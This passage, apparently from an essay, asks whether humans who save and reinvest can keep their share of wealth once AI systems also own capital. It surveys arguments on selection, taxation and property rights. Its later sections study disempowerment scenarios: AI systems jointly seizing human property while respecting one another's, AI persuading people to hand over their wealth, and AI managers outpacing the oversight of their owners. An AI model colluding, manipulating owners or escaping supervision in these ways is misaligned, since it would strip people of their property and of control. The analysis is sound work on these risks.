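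The less patient person gains share because they tire of consumption more slowly. Patience alone would therefore be a poor guide to who ends up owning the most, since expansive goals also give people an advantage.

The people who keep their wealth longest need not be well informed, either. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, note that markets can fail to favour accurate beliefs when patience and beliefs are correlated. A very patient sect with inaccurate beliefs could keep its wealth longer than better-informed people who spent more.

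### Does selection favour kindness, fanaticism or growth?

Christiano took a hopeful view of this process in 2013. He argued that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness, because anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to gather resources, whatever they want them for. He expected that over a thousand years, people's wishes about their own lives would lose influence to wishes about what society becomes. He thought these long-term wishes would be only modestly worse than his own.

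Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes every step. He uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which describes how groups' shares of a population change:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share, f is its growth rate and f̄ is the average growth rate for everyone. The same equation describes wealth if f is a group's return minus the fraction of its wealth it spends. The return cancels out, as it did in the first section, so a group gains share whenever it spends a smaller fraction of its wealth than the average.

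In one of Crawford's examples, 1% of the population initially cares about the long term and shares Christiano's values, while 0.2% are fanatics. The first group grows at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and everyone else at 1. The first group rises to just over 20% of the population, then declines as the fanatics overtake it. Crawford admits that no group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently, but he cites fanatical movements that spread very fast in frightening times, including Nazism and Maoism.

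Humanity's share of wealth includes fanatics' fortunes as well as everyone else's, so Crawford's example is a better objection to Christiano's optimism than to the three-group arithmetic. A future in which humans own 91% of all wealth could still be dreadful if the people who saved were fanatics.

Crawford also doubts that caring about the future brings influence. Careful people know how badly a drastic plan could turn out, so they hesitate, while a politician with short-term aims may reshape institutions without thinking about the next century. This objection is strongest where influence requires bold action, as it might in a race to launch probes. It applies less to reinvesting dividends, which a cautious person can do for decades.

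Patel, by contrast, said on his podcast that he expects evolution to act on AI systems and the firms that use them, and to favour whatever grows. An entity that likes to hire human performers will probably accumulate less than one that always wants more computing power. Imas answered that evolution might strengthen people's taste for human company, because those who have it are more likely to find a mate. Patel said that would depend on how people reproduced, and Trammell added that slow reproduction might not matter much if people could live forever.

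Like Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts, Christiano's patient altruist and Patel's growth-seeker behave identically until the altruist starts to use the resources. Selection can favour the growth-seeker only after that point.

Selection would also favor the thriftiest AI systems. If nine-tenths of AI wealth in the example belonged to systems that also used up 2% of their wealth a year, the human share would settle at 99% instead of 91%. The long-run result depends only on the thriftiest humans and the thriftiest AI systems.

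### AI systems have to spend as well

An AI that wants anything besides wealth must eventually use some of its wealth, as AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit points out in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.) Economic models usually treat humans as the only consumers, but Kulveit argues that if AI systems own capital and spend it on their own goals, that should probably count as consumption too. Mowshowitz writes that AI systems don't consume in the usual sense, so pushing owners to consume more would only speed up humans' loss of power.

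The disagreement matters most if AI spends steadily. If AI used up 1% of its wealth a year, humans in the three-group example would own 99% of all wealth after 230 years, and their share would still be rising.

An AI that saves first and spends everything at the end would give humans no such help. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and all humans use up 2% of their wealth a year, as in the first section. After 300 years the AI owns 80% of all wealth and turns all of it into paperclips. Humans' share of the remaining productive resources then rises from 20% to 100%, but only because the AI's resources are gone, and humans own no more than they did before.

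AI systems would also have to pay for the computers they run on. When the computing earns an income, this is a business expense rather than consumption. Competition could still push the price of AI labour down to little more than its running costs, so a system that began with no capital could save almost nothing. This might delay AI in acquiring its first 1% of wealth, but it would not slow the growth of an AI that already had capital to invest.

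### Higher returns and human scruples

People who reinvest everything have no spending left to cut, so they cannot make up for a lower return by saving more. If AI earned one percentage point more than humans in the three-group example, it would own half of all wealth after about 238 years. This would undo nearly everything the reinvestors had achieved, since AI reaches the same share after 230 years when everyone spends 2% and returns are equal.

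Scruples can lower returns. Crawford thinks ruthless groups may gain influence because they ignore limits that decent people accept. Human reinvestors might refuse to make addictive products or to drive poorer people off their land. If this lowered their annual return by half a percentage point, AI would catch up with them after about 460 years. Human law could reduce AI's advantage by holding its companies to the same limits.

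AI's own spending, its higher returns and human restraint in business each either change the consumption gap or add to it as a difference in spending would. People could in principle estimate each one and put it into the formula. Theft and conquest are different, because no rate of saving protects wealth that someone else can take.

### When saving is not what decides control

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay on the website LessWrong, compares humans to the European aristocracy. These landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power. Within 100 to 200 years they became minor figures, even in countries where nobody overthrew them. The most profitable new capital was factories, railways and canals, and much of it belonged to newcomers who had started small and reinvested.

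The landowners could have avoided this by owning a share of every new business, but the essay argues that nobody can really do so. Stock market funds hold established companies, while much of the growth comes from new ones. Investors also don't know what a new business is worth, so they let its founders keep part of the gain. If existing owners lose even 1% to newcomers in each round of investment, and the newcomers do the investing in the next round, the original owners' share shrinks toward zero. The growth rate cancelled out in the first section's formula, but here faster growth speeds up the loss because it brings the rounds closer together.

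A leak like this is far more damaging than spending, because AI gains what humans lose. If 1% of the reinvestors' wealth went to AI systems every year, while the other humans leaked nothing and kept spending 2% of theirs, AI would own half of all wealth after about 136 years. That is sooner than if every human spent 2% and nobody leaked anything.

Commenters on the essay raised two good objections. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, though another replied that they are a tiny remnant of the old landowning class. The other objection was that if people could build AI systems that were completely loyal and as capable as any rival, the newcomers would be working for the existing owners, as if the aristocrats had entered the Industrial Revolution with their share of the industrialists devoted to enriching them. On this view, how much wealth leaks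 depends on how well people solve the alignment problem, and it could be close to zero.

The essay adds that owners often have little control over what they own. Someone with a small stake in thousands of companies has no reason to watch any one of them closely, while each company's managers think about it all day. AI managers who worked faster than their shareholders could follow would be even harder to supervise.

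Kulveit goes further and questions whether ownership would mean anything. Much of what people own is an entry in a database that a company or a state keeps, and it stays theirs because the state is able and willing to enforce their ownership. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, humans' share of capital would fall to zero, then their share of useful military power, and then their control of the state. The reinvestors in the three-group example would prevent the first step, but the state might then depend on them instead of the human majority.

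AI systems might also change what people want. Kulveit compares adults dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents, who can usually change what she wants just by explaining the consequences or showing her something new. If the reinvestors had consumed nothing for two centuries and an AI then persuaded them to hand over their wealth, the human share could collapse in a year.

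He offers a rough calculation of how neglected questions add up. If an analysis assumes the answers to ten questions, any of which could reverse its result, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the analysis holds in only about 0.6% of cases. This is too harsh because it treats the answers as independent. For instance, a state that is still accountable to humans is also more likely to protect human property. But the three-group example assumes stable property, loyal managers and unchanged human wishes, and any one of these could matter more than a percentage point of spending.

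Guive Assadi is more confident that property would last. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that AI systems that could own property would hesitate to take it from humans, since they might be the next to lose theirs. He thinks people respect property mainly because it helps them coordinate, and only secondarily because of innate human values. The AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) includes the claim that AI systems would not kill humans or steal from them, because doing so would undermine a system that was extremely valuable to the AI systems themselves.

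Assadi's argument works only if AI systems expect that taking from humans would put their own property at risk. As Mowshowitz suggests, they might agree to seize human property and respect one another's. They could easily tell humans from AI systems and limit the seizures to humans. Even if Assadi is right, his argument protects humans only from theft, and spending and leaks would still have the same effects.

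### If the majority taxes the savers

The human majority in the example might not accept owning 8% of all wealth. Trammell and Patel think that, unless the rich become unusually generous, a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. The tax's effect on humanity's share depends on whether AIs that own capital pay it too.

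Suppose the government takes 1% of the reinvestors' wealth each year and gives it to the other humans, who keep using up 2% of everything they have. The table compares this with the same tax on both the reinvestors and AI.

| Who pays the 1% tax | Human share after 230 years | Human share in the long run | Other humans' share of all wealth after 230 years | Other humans' share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
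| Nobody | 92% | 91% | 8% | Close to 0% |
| Human reinvestors only | 74% | Falls towards 0% | 47% | Falls towards 0% |
| Human reinvestors and AI | 97% | 95% | 63% | 50% |

A tax on human savers alone helps the majority for a few centuries but lets AI outgrow everyone, and AI would own half of all wealth after about 315 years. If AI pays the tax too, the reinvestors keep their tenfold lead over it, and the yearly payments to the other humans eventually offset the share of wealth they would otherwise lose by spending. These other humans could go on spending 2% forever and still own half the world's wealth.

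The second kind of tax needs a government that can make AI pay. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel thinks AI systems might accept moderate taxes, much as American workers do. He estimates that an American with a six-figure income gives roughly a fifth of it to old people, most of them strangers. Workers pay because leaving the country or breaking the law would be worse, though they might not if the rate were 99%. He also worries that AI companies would move to a country with minimal taxes and no controls, which is one reason the tax would have to be global.

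A commenter on Patel's essay replied that groups that lose economic power rarely keep political power, citing the European aristocracy. If that is right, the reinvestors are a threat to the majority as well as a protection against AI. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes the danger of a static society with a permanent ruling caste that has less reason to care about other people once it no longer needs their labour. The majority would do better to pass the tax while they still own most of the wealth, which they do for only about the first 105 years in the untaxed example.
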